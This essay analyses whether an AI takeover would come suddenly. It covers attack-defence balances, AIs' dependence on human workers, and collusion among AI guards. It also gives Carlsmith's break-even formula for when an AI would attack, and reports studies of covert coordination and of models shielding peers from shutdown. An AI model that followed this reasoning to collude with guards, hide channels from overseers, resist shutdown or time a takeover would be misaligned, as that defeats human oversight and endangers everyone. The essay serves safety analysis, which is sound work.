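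Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, partly from a graph in which death rates from conflict show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. An attack could be very easy and still kill nobody if everyone is afraid to launch it.

### When both sides spend more

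Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides increase their spending in step. In their example, a wall along half a border does little good because the attacker goes round it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. In their models, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their main example for computers is a system with ten unknown flaws. Each side finds some of the flaws at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that it alone has found. On average, the number it can use is:

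attacker's finds × (10 − defender's finds) / 10

The table shows what happens when the two sides search equally hard. The last column is a further calculation from the same assumptions.

| Flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker knows | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

An attacker that needs many flaws does best when each side finds five, and does steadily worse as both find more. But if a single flaw is enough, the defender gains very little until it finds the last one, a sharp threshold that makes people safe once the defender crosses it.

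A better attacker gains a lot when the defender finds about half the flaws. If the defender finds five out of ten, an attacker that finds all ten has five that the defender missed, instead of the 2.5 it would have on average if it also found only five. Once the defender has found all ten, being better gives the attacker no advantage.

This works only if defenders can cover every way in, and if covering one closes it. Missile defence may not meet both conditions. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping one missile, then ten missiles against ten interceptors leave one to get through on average, while a thousand against a thousand leave a hundred. Firing enough interceptors to wall off a ship would probably fail, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but think defensive drones might succeed, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack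 several targets in turn.

AI could break the assumption that the two sides search independently. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But if the attacker's model is much better, it may find flaws that the defender's model would never find. Programmers also keep writing code with new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them.

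### Cyberattacks

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, about seven months after the company first treated a model as "High". AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks also points to rapid improvement. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the US government briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of such models' hacking abilities.

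This evidence shows what attackers could do, but the balance also depends on what defenders do with the same models. Firefox's developers can fix every flaw that GPT-6 Cyber found, but a fix does not protect users until they install it, as GLM 5.3's attacks on the same browser showed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. Many organisations take months, and AI that finds flaws faster does not by itself make a hospital install updates faster.

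Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects defence to win in the end. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he accepts that an attacker with sole use of a superintelligent tool for finding software flaws would do well in the short term. But if such tools were widely available, he argues, developers would run them before releasing any software. He expects the remaining flaws to be mostly in unimportant programs, or where it is hard to specify what the software should do.

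Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts, and his graph of falling error rates comes from a survey by an AI research tool. His stronger argument is that if millions of superintelligent AIs could not write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much weaker than the people predicting it think. That seems right, but people benefit only if those AIs are willing to write the code for them.

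If Buterin is right, the danger from cyberattack would rise and then fall as AI improved. An AI would have to attack during the dangerous period, or use that period to stop people from securing their systems.

### Biological attacks

Buterin was responding to the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, an AI kills most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030. He objects that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the best AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-best should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings.

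He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, telling people quickly when they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to fifteen people would reach fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. If the measures cut spread only ninefold, each patient would infect about 1.7 people and the disease would still spread.

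So epidemics have a tipping point, at one new infection per patient, and steady investment in defence could eventually bring a disease below that point. Buterin's factors are rough, though, and multiplying them assumes the measures do not overlap. A designed disease could also be worse than any natural one, and he says these measures would not stop certain more exotic biological threats or tiny killer drones.

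He doesn't claim that people would come through a biological war well. His argument only requires that an attack would have a high chance of partly failing, because an AI that already held a powerful position would then have a good reason not to try. His defences also work only if the AI doesn't control all local security forces, can't hack everyone's defences at once, and hasn't persuaded people that defence is unnecessary. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have their own AI to check what they read. He thinks it might be enough if politicians, officials and key staff at companies had one.

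Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, but doubted that anyone would be in a position to prepare. In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal, and the leading company's AI drives rivals out of business or arranges for them to merge. He also feared that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of each other, but he expected making an AI safe to delay a company by more than that.

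The researcher Tom Davidson answered that a delay of six months may not matter much, because building physical infrastructure takes years. This is a good reply if the attacker also needs years to build something, but not if the attack needs little equipment.

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, argued that if all the best AIs were on the same side, people would be asking their enemies to design their defences, and the AIs could do the job badly. Davidson thought the AIs might get caught, because a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences, ask human experts for their own fifty, and be suspicious of any good idea the AI had left out. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that the staff would never agree on what the gaps meant. He accepted that things would be different if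 the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences built.

Yudkowsky pointed out that companies did not build an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions until after those delusions had appeared, and asked why anyone should expect them to build other defences sooner. This is a fair question about motivation, but one example cannot show how governments would respond to a threat to everyone's lives.

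These replies don't rebut most of Buterin's argument about disease, but they do dispute who would control the AIs that build the defences. That gives simple equipment an advantage, because an air filter keeps working whichever AI controls the building's software, as long as someone has installed it and the fans still run. Kokotajlo also conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, though he still expected people to lose it.

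### Nuclear retaliation

Some supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine believe that advanced AI could overcome even nuclear deterrence. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, has suggested that robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, were more doubtful in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. In their view, even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the attacker exposed to retaliation, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would destroy all ten only about 60% of the time. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real target, and the defender could add to its doubts with cheap measures such as decoys or netting over roads.

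In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) think a cyberattack on the networks that carry nuclear launch orders may be more plausible than finding every weapon. They also expect dangerous periods if AI improves faster than armed forces adapt, which could easily happen because even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani were discussing one country's attack on another. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory warn that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter. Retaliation would also be harder, since a country might have to bomb data centres on its own territory. Missiles that survive an attack might therefore protect people less from an AI than they protect countries from each other.

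### What AI still needs from people

Even without usable weapons, people could harm an AI by refusing to work for it. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. Robots would have to repair the power grid and data centres, and eventually mine quartz, make it into chips and build new power stations. In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

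An AI that killed everybody before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. Occupying armies have often kept a conquered country's miners and railway workers in their jobs. An AI might therefore hold a decisive advantage before it was self-sufficient. Strikes and sabotage could still hurt it during that time, although people would also suffer if the power went off.

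Forecasts of when this dependence will end differ widely. In a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra estimated ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and robots, gave a median of fifty years, with less than a 10% chance that the dependence ends within twenty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never ends.

Lee is pessimistic partly because small delivery robots he had written about six years earlier seemed ready to spread everywhere and still hadn't. He thinks that robot hands are far worse than human ones at handling objects, and that a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week cannot replace a worker. Cotra thinks the robots' poor intelligence holds them back more than their bodies do, in which case better AI could make existing designs much more useful.

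The number of robots is easier to measure than their usefulness. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that robot production across all types has doubled about every three years on average. For humanoid robots, the supply of high-precision gears limits output to about 500,000 a year, roughly thirty times the current level.

In ten years, factories would make about 170,000 humanoid robots a year if that figure doubled every three years, or about 17 million if it doubled every year and suppliers could make enough gears. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Machines simpler than humanoids could do much of that work, but her forecast still seems to require growth much closer to the faster rate, or some new kind of machine. She takes the possibility of new machines seriously, and mentions very small, partly biological ones that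 copy themselves.

Chip factories may take longer to automate. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on that knowledge, since a chip shortage is already holding the companies back. She also said somebody still needs to work out how automated the factories are today at TSMC, the main maker of advanced chips.

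Once machines can do all the work, they could multiply quickly. *The industrial explosion* estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Binder also finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he used tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. His estimate assumes full automation, so it doesn't show when AI will stop needing people.

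Before that, *The industrial explosion* predicts a stage in which AIs direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Each worker would then produce far more, so a strike could harm an AI more than it would now. But a person who follows instructions through an earpiece is easier to replace than an engineer. People's ability to hurt an AI by stopping work might therefore grow for a while and then shrink quickly.

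### Does the dependence end all at once?

In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how machines in a single industry could stop depending on people. If everyone stopped farming today, the machines would stand idle and output would fall to zero. She calls machines adequate once they can produce something without people, however badly. They reach parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess programs have already reached supremacy, because a human partner makes them play worse.

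Cotra thinks AI is close to adequacy in AI research and will reach it later in the industries that supply chips and power. Each industry could automate gradually, but AI would become self-sufficient only when it was adequate in every industry in its supply chain. If robots could run the mines and power stations but not the chip factories, for example, the AI could not replace its chips. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI is self-sufficient, because a few people will still be doing odd jobs and it won't be clear how hard they would be to replace.

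An AI might also survive even if it isn't yet self-sufficient when people stop working. It would need electricity all the time, but its chips could last for years, which would give it time to automate the jobs people had done. If it could keep its computers running for three years without people but needed four years to automate those jobs, it would fail. If better robots cut the four years to two, it would survive. When the two times are nearly equal, a small improvement in robots would decide whether the AI survives, so there is a tipping point even if robots improve very gradually.

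The number of people an AI needs also matters. Cotra says that once AIs depend on only a few thousand or a few hundred people, they might get by with those they had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Lee doubts that the number will fall that low soon, because the remaining jobs will be scattered across the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces. An AI would struggle to control millions of workers in many countries, though it would also be hard for those workers to organise a strike.

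### What would make the threshold sharp

The most plausible route to a sharp threshold is through software, because power grids, disease sensors, robots and the networks that carry military orders all depend on it. An AI that could break into nearly all of these systems might disable several defences in one day, even if each would have taken years to defeat separately. The danger would be greatest if most countries used the same systems, if the attacker could find flaws that no defender's model could find, and if people had already handed control of their defences to that AI.

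How suddenly the AI gained its lead would also matter. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between their levels of power stay the same. He thought the worst case was a single discovery that let one AI improve itself immediately and find the other possible improvements before anyone else.

Even after an AI could win a war against humans, human resistance would still matter as long as the AI needed willing workers to keep its hardware running. If it took decades more for AIs to do without those workers, they could take control long before they could maintain their own machines.

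Some defences would make a shift of power to AI more gradual because an AI would have to defeat them one at a time. Examples include submarines that are out of contact, power stations that people can run by hand, and air filters that don't need a network. Secure software in the most important systems would also help, even if everything else remained easy to hack. These defences all take time to build, and a country that waits until an AI is clearly dangerous may have to depend on that AI to build them.

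## One AI or many

A country that needs an AI to build its defences could use a different AI from the one it fears. There will probably be many to choose from, and people might use some to keep the others in check, so that no single AI could ever take over. But a group of AIs might be able to take over even if none of its members could alone, so a world with many AIs may have several thresholds.

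In his essay on first critical tries, Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage by whether one AI could take over alone and, if not, how closely several would have to act together.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without any other AI's cooperation, for example by copying itself onto stolen hardware and disabling the world's armies on its own. Disaster would then require only that this one AI try to take over. Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any AI from having this advantage, and should aim to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI. This would be hard if an AI copied or improved itself very fast.

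What counts as one AI depends partly on its goals. Carlsmith roughly treats copies of a model as a single agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world. By this definition, a million copies that each care only about themselves would be a million agents. The number of AIs in use is therefore a poor guide to the number of sides in a conflict.

A group of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if its members could take over together and are able to organise the attempt. For example, the AI that flies an army's drones, the one that runs its communications and the one that monitors them both might agree to act on the same night. All of them would have to want to take over. Carlsmith thinks a coordination advantage is harder to avoid than a unilateral one, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others.

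AIs with a *short-term correlation* advantage could disempower people without ever coordinating, if enough of them sought power at around the same time. As in Christiano's second story, a war or a huge blackout might lead many AIs to seize what they could, each for itself. One commenter on the essay thought practically any outside event could prompt this. Carlsmith considers this kind of advantage the hardest to avoid, because keeping the AIs from communicating does not prevent it. But he adds that the AIs are very unlikely to all act at exactly the same moment by chance, so the danger depends on how long people have to respond.

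With a *long-term correlation* advantage, the AIs' bids for power can be much further apart in time. One AI might escape and copy itself across data centres in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later without knowing about the first. Carlsmith thinks this kind of advantage is easier to avoid than a short-term one, because people have time to deal with each escape. If an AI escaped every six months and people took three months to contain each one, they would face only one at a time. If they took two years, four would usually be loose at once.

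Carlsmith also says in a footnote that there may be no definite point at which an AI gets a decisive advantage, only a succession of AIs that are each more likely to succeed. The same could be true of groups of AIs.

### Using AIs to guard AIs

Carlsmith argues that preventing a unilateral advantage may create a coordination advantage. Suppose developers build an AI so powerful that only other powerful AIs can stop it from taking over alone. People use those other AIs to watch it, protect computer networks and run armed forces. The first AI and the others may then be strong enough together to defeat everyone else.

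Carlsmith thinks people will probably come to need such guards, but he lists several ways they might avoid it. Some of the guarding could be done by people, by ordinary technology that people can check for themselves, or by AI systems that are not agents, which do not pursue goals of their own. Strong defences would also reduce the need for guards.

These exceptions are more convincing for some dangers than for others. People can check that an air filter works, but they may not be able to follow what a superintelligent assistant is doing, or to stop a superintelligent hacker in time without an agent of their own. A needs only one route to power, so the exceptions would have to cover every route.

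A and its guards could win together. Suppose A has a strength of 40, each of three guards has 20, and people have 30 without any AI agents. Suppose also that allies' strengths add up and the stronger side wins. In the table, the first number is the total strength of A and any guards that join it, and the second is the total strength of everyone else.

| | No guard joins A | One joins | Two join |
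|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 against 90 | 60 against 70 | 80 against 50 |
| After every AI doubles in strength | 80 against 150 | 120 against 110 | 160 against 70 |

In both rows, A is twice as strong as each guard and cannot win alone. But after the doubling it needs only one guard to join it, instead of two, because people supply a much smaller share of their side's strength.

The guards could also let A win by doing nothing, just as soldiers who stay in barracks can let a coup succeed. At first all three would have to stand aside, but after the doubling two would be enough.

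Even so, the guards might be unable to coordinate with A. Carlsmith notes that they and A may have no way to communicate without people noticing, and he thinks blocking secret channels could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat better than humans. Blocking every channel would be hard, because a guard has to read at least some of what A produces. The AI safety group Redwood Research also describes how many OpenAI agents improvised channels of their own in 2026. The guards may also need much less communication to stand aside than to fight alongside A.

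Finally, AIs that could take over together might not want to. Carlsmith compares them with people. Nobody today could take over the world alone, but some groups may already be able to take over their own countries. Most governments would fall if all their soldiers turned on them. This rarely happens, partly because soldiers are loyal and partly because a soldier who rebels without knowing whether the others will follow takes an enormous risk.

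### Why joining can be sudden

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied choices of this kind, which depend on how many others have already acted. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

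If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, and Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what the group does.

Suppose the 100 people are AIs, and each will join a takeover once the number of others who have joined reaches its threshold. A stronger AI needs fewer allies to have a good chance of winning, so the thresholds fall as the AIs improve. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2.

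The same jump occurs if the spread stays at 12.2 and the average falls. With an average threshold of 30, about one AI in the hundred rebels. With an average of 26, about three do, and with an average of 24, nearly all do. If the average fell by one each year, there would be only a few rebels for a long time, and then the number would rise from about three to nearly a hundred within two years, even if every AI's power grew smoothly throughout.

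Carlsmith gives several reasons why an AI might join a first mover's revolt without any earlier agreement. The revolt might make people more vulnerable, or the AI might want a share of the winnings. It might also expect to be worse off if people put down the revolt.

These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out AIs that would fight on people's side. Each such AI would make a revolt less likely to succeed, so the others would need to see more AIs revolting before they joined. The basic model also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. In Granovetter's simulations of the first crowd, giving friends more influence than strangers usually reduced the riot of 100 to a single rioter. Keeping AIs from learning about each other's behaviour might therefore stop a revolt from spreading, even if it did not change what any of them wanted.

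Mistakes can restart a stalled revolt. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 at the point where Granovetter's jump occurs. When everybody followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone joined in about a quarter of the groups. When people mistakenly went against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, nearly everyone joined in all the groups within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed only about 10 rounds, because larger groups make more mistakes that can lead others to join.

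This is worrying because there could be millions of AIs. But in the simulations, people who acted by mistake could stop and rejoin later, whereas people would probably shut down an AI that rebelled by mistake and then look for others like it.

### AIs that check each other

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask in a draft paper whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future, a question they call the polarity problem. They tentatively conclude that several would be safer. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have about a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will share humanity's values, and people may also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

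This argument works best if the AIs' values are independent. If each of twenty AIs has a separate 10% chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one does is 88%, but it stays at 10% if all twenty are copies of one model. A few allies may also not be enough to win, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

They also have a simple model of when several AIs would survive. The first AI starts preparing an attack as soon as it can. The second starts later, by a period called the lag, and prepares a defence. The first AI wins if:

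attack time < lag + defence time

If the first AI's attack takes 30 days, and the second AI lags by 15 days and needs 3 for its defence, the second AI is safe by day 18. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the first AI wins before the second has started its defence. The length of takeoff makes no difference in this model as long as it is the same for both AIs, so a slow takeoff would not by itself protect the second AI.

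Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that an attack will probably take less time than the defence, and also less time than the lag. Either condition would produce a single winner, so their model gives reason to doubt that the safer outcome will happen. But the model leaves out people's efforts to catch the first AI while it prepares.

If several AIs survive, they may find it hard to unite. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion tends to get harder as AIs become more numerous, know different things and have opposing roles, such as auditors and competitors. Researchers at King's College London similarly favour diverse AI systems that could balance and correct one another. If AIs' ability to coordinate improves by degrees, as Barnett expects, people may also catch some small, clumsy conspiracies before a large one succeeds.

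Recruiting allies is also risky for A. If each guard independently had a 10% chance of reporting it, A would have only about a 12% chance of approaching twenty without being reported. But twenty copies of one guard would probably all respond the same way, so persuading them all might be no harder than persuading one. Different guards are therefore much better protection than copies of one guard.

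### What current models do

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that trying to predict AI agents' behaviour by pure reasoning was basically doomed, and that the alternative was to study existing models carefully. He pointed out that nobody worries about Siri conspiring to send everyone the wrong way to the grocery store. Siri was incapable of conspiring, but researchers have since tested much more capable models.

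In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave large language models (LLMs) a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light that Bob sees. Bob earns them both 10 points if he guesses the animal correctly and loses them 10 if he guesses wrong, but they have never agreed what the light means. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between Bob and the animal, which guarantees a total of 5.

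In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated a light as usually meaning a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning a dog. Overall, the models scored well below the 5 points they could have had for certain. GPT-5.2 did worse when told its partner was an identical copy, because it then nearly always switched on the light, whichever animal it saw. More capable models were not reliably better. But the models consistently chose the safe option when Hayler and colleagues gave them a shared set of written principles for coordination.

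Models do better when they only have to choose the same thing. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where players try to give the same answer without communicating. The models often matched or beat people, though they struggled when the obvious answer depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better, which is another reason to choose guards unlike the AI they guard.

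AIs may be able to coordinate without being willing to. *Colosseum* (2026) gave agents secret channels during a cooperative task and found that most models showed some tendency to collude, although they often planned in writing to collude and then did not act on the plan.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is more worrying for anyone who wants to use AIs as guards. All eight models in the study sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to, even when they recognised that the other model was uncooperative. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggested several possible causes, including patterns learned from human writing, a general reluctance to harm other agents and "AI solidarity". The cause matters because a guard that is reluctant to harm any agent might protect another AI from shutdown but still oppose that AI if it attacked people.

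Groups of AIs can also switch suddenly from one habit to another. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), AI agents met in pairs and tried to say the same word. Once the whole group had settled on a word, the researchers worked out what share of the agents would have to always use a different word to make the group switch. With a DeepSeek model, 3% was enough to move the group to another word, but moving it back took more than 63%.

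Flint and colleagues found that some changes from one word to another were impossible directly but possible through a third word. A group that seems very stable in one test may therefore be easy to change by another route. But the agents had nothing at stake in their choice of word, and switching words is much easier than switching sides in a war.

Together, these experiments give little reason to think that today's models could organise a takeover with unfamiliar models. They give more reason to doubt that a model will always report or restrain another, and a model acting as a guard could fail to do so without being part of any plan.

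### Whether many AIs remove the threshold

Having many AIs could prevent any single AI from becoming too powerful for humans to resist, provided that its rivals are close behind and willing to oppose it. It probably only delays the point at which a group of AIs acting together could do so. As AIs take over more of the work of defence, people depend more on the AIs that remain loyal, and fewer AIs have to change sides for people to lose.

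The group threshold could disappear if people's strength without AI agents grew as fast as the AIs' strength. In the earlier example, suppose people's own strength had doubled from 30 to 60 along with everyone else's. A and one guard would then have 120 against 140, and people would still win. That balance would be easier to maintain with tools that people can check, defences that work without an AI's cooperation, and guards whose loyalty does not depend on what the other AIs do.

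Having many AIs also makes the threshold harder to see. A developer could compare A with its guards every month and find that none of them was pulling ahead, while the number of guards that A needed fell from two to one. The threshold would depend on the AIs' loyalties and on what they expected each other to do, which tests of their abilities would not measure.

Human resistance could also matter for longer if some AIs fought on people's side. A coalition of AIs that was almost certain to win might still lose many of its data centres to loyal AIs, and its members might then fight over what was left. These risks would give them a reason to hesitate, though people could suffer badly in both fights.

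Developers could test an AI guard by having another AI invite it to collude, then checking whether it reports the invitation. Failing the test would be a clear warning, but passing would not prove the guard loyal, because it might have recognised the test.

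## Whether an AI would wait until it could win

An AI that behaves well may be loyal, or it may be waiting until it is more likely to win. The treacherous turn depends on the AI waiting. If AIs attack while their chances are poor, people will probably see some of them fail, so even a sharp threshold in power need not surprise anyone.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out what would make a takeover attempt rational for an AI. The AI must be able to make a plan and stick to it, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful to it. An AI that only wants to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that lasts a month. Carlsmith thinks the usual arguments that AIs will have such long-term goals are weak, because training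 an AI to make money over the next year does not obviously give it goals about the far future.

Whether such an AI would try to take over then depends on five things. The first is how satisfied it would be without a takeover. The second is its ambition, or how much it values the world it would control afterwards. The third is its inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, as someone might want the money in a bank but refuse to steal it. The fourth is its chance of success, and the fifth is its aversion to failure, or how bad a failed attempt would be for it.

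### The break-even chance

Carlsmith assumes that the AI roughly weighs up expected values, so his five factors fit into a short formula. Suppose the AI puts a value on peace, on victory and on failure. The value of victory combines ambition and inhibition, so an AI that hates lying gets less out of a victory won by lies. If its chance of winning is *p*, an attack is worth, on average:

*p* × victory + (1 − *p*) × failure

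The AI should attack if this is more than the value of peace. Solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of winning at which an attack is worthwhile:

break-even chance = (peace − failure) / (victory − failure)

The table gives some invented examples, on a scale where ruling an undamaged world is worth 100.

| The AI's situation | Peace | Failure | Victory | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
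| It gets most of what it wants peacefully | 90 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| It expects its developer to replace it | 20 | 0 | 100 | 20% |
| It expects replacement, and failure is hardly worse | 20 | 15 | 100 | 6% |
| It expects replacement, but failure is far worse | 20 | −100 | 100 | 60% |
| It gets most of what it wants peacefully, and a war would ruin much of the world | 90 | 0 | 80 | never |

All five AIs could be equally powerful, so when an AI acts depends on its goals and prospects as well as its strength. Measuring its abilities would not be enough to predict when it would act.

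Under the same formula, human resistance can matter even to an AI that is certain to win. Carlsmith imagines someone who would love to rule a flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. Similarly, if an AI already had 90 and people could do enough damage to make victory worth only 80, it would do better to stay at peace even if it were certain to win. Victory would also be worth less if the AI had to share power with other AIs.

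If the chance of winning rises slowly, AIs with different break-even points will act at very different times. In the contest formula used earlier, if the AI's relative strength doubles every year and *m* is 1, its chance of winning takes about five years to rise from 20% to 90%. An AI that expected to be replaced might therefore attack five years before a contented one would. When *m* is 10, the same rise takes about six months, and the two attacks could come almost together.

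### When takeover is nearly free

Carlsmith uses the five factors to re-examine the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover, which he finds in Bostrom and in much of Yudkowsky's writing. He thinks the argument depends very heavily on one premise, that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different routes.

If an AI is nearly certain that it could take over, its aversion to failure stops mattering, and it only has to prefer victory to peace slightly. If it has many ways to take over, its inhibitions matter less too, because an AI trained not to lie or kill can look for a way that its training does not cover. Almost any lasting goal might then make takeover worthwhile to the AI.

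Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make spares. Carlsmith points out that the plan would be much less appealing if it carried even a 1% risk of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed. If the AI is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip and cares about nothing else, the takeover needs a 99.9% chance of success just to break even.

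Once takeover is harder than this, the argument depends on what a particular AI wants and what it stands to lose. If the only routes involve hacking data centres or lying to people, Carlsmith thinks even fairly crude training against such behaviour might sometimes hold an AI back. He does not find the classic premise absurd, and says the situation would be extremely scary if it were true. But he thinks the incentives of weaker AIs matter as well, partly because those AIs could help people make later ones safe.

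Barnett commented that the essay seemed to leave out his argument that an AI could get rich under the law instead of going to war. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, replied that this argument fits into the framework as a claim about how satisfied an AI would be without a takeover. That seems right, and it means Barnett's optimism depends on what the AI would have if it kept the peace. An AI with property and legal rights might well value peace at 90, but one that owns nothing and faces deletion next month might not.

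### An advantage that will not last

In the online discussion of Barnett's outline, one commenter argued that a hostile AI might not wait, because people would be using powerful AI to make rapid progress on alignment and might soon have loyal AIs as capable as the hostile one. If a hostile AI were well ahead, it might suspect that its lead was temporary and use it quickly. It would have little time to negotiate a large transfer of power, and negotiating would give up the advantage of surprise. A state that starts a preventive war reasons the same way when it attacks because it expects to get weaker.

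Barnett rejected the assumption that hostile AIs would unite against people and the AIs loyal to them. His objection is good if the temporary advantage belongs to AIs in general. But a single AI could also have such an advantage, for example if it had found a way to escape its developer's computers that the developer was about to block.

To allow for this, the value of peace has to include the chance to attack later. Suppose an AI cares only about winning, and has a 30% chance of winning if it attacks today and a 90% chance if it can wait two years. If it has a 50% chance of lasting that long without being retrained or replaced, waiting gives it a 45% chance of winning overall, so it waits. If it has only a 25% chance of lasting, waiting gives it a 22.5% chance of winning, so it attacks now.

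Developers who replace their models every few months leave each one little time to wait. This could lead a model to attack early, unless it expects its successors to share its goals, in which case it can leave the attack to them. Barak doubted that a model would identify with its successors in this way.

An AI with a temporary advantage could attack suddenly without having passed a point where humans could no longer resist it. It would act when its chances of winning were about to fall, even if they had never been better than 30%.

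### Failed attempts as warnings

If some AIs attack when they are likely to lose, their failures could warn people about the rest. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that AIs will pass through a long middle stage of power. They compare this stage to the position of Microsoft today, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world. They expect people to notice and correct problems with AIs at this stage, as OpenAI did with successive versions of GPT.

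How many failures people see depends on when AIs choose to act. If every attempt has a 20% chance of success, there will be four failures on average before the first success. If AIs wait until they have a 90% chance, there will be no failures at all before the first success in nine cases out of ten. (Both figures assume that the odds stay the same from one attempt to the next, though people would presumably improve their defences after a failure.)

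In the table, making failure much worse for an AI that expects replacement raises its break-even chance of success from 20% to 60%. That delays its attack, and people might use the extra time to make sure that its chances never reach 60%. But if they do, people can expect, on average, fewer than one failed attack before the first success, instead of four. Making peace better for an AI also gives it more to lose, and has the same side effect.

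One participant in the Barak discussion proposed a way to provoke an early attack that would serve as a warning. Suppose an AI's chance of winning rises by one percentage point a day and it will attack at 23%. It will behave well for 22 days. If its developer can make it believe its chances are five points better than they are, it will attack on day 18, when it has only an 18% chance. People would probably survive and could study what went wrong. But the participant did not know how they would then fix the AI, and an AI that suspected the trick could wait for higher apparent odds.

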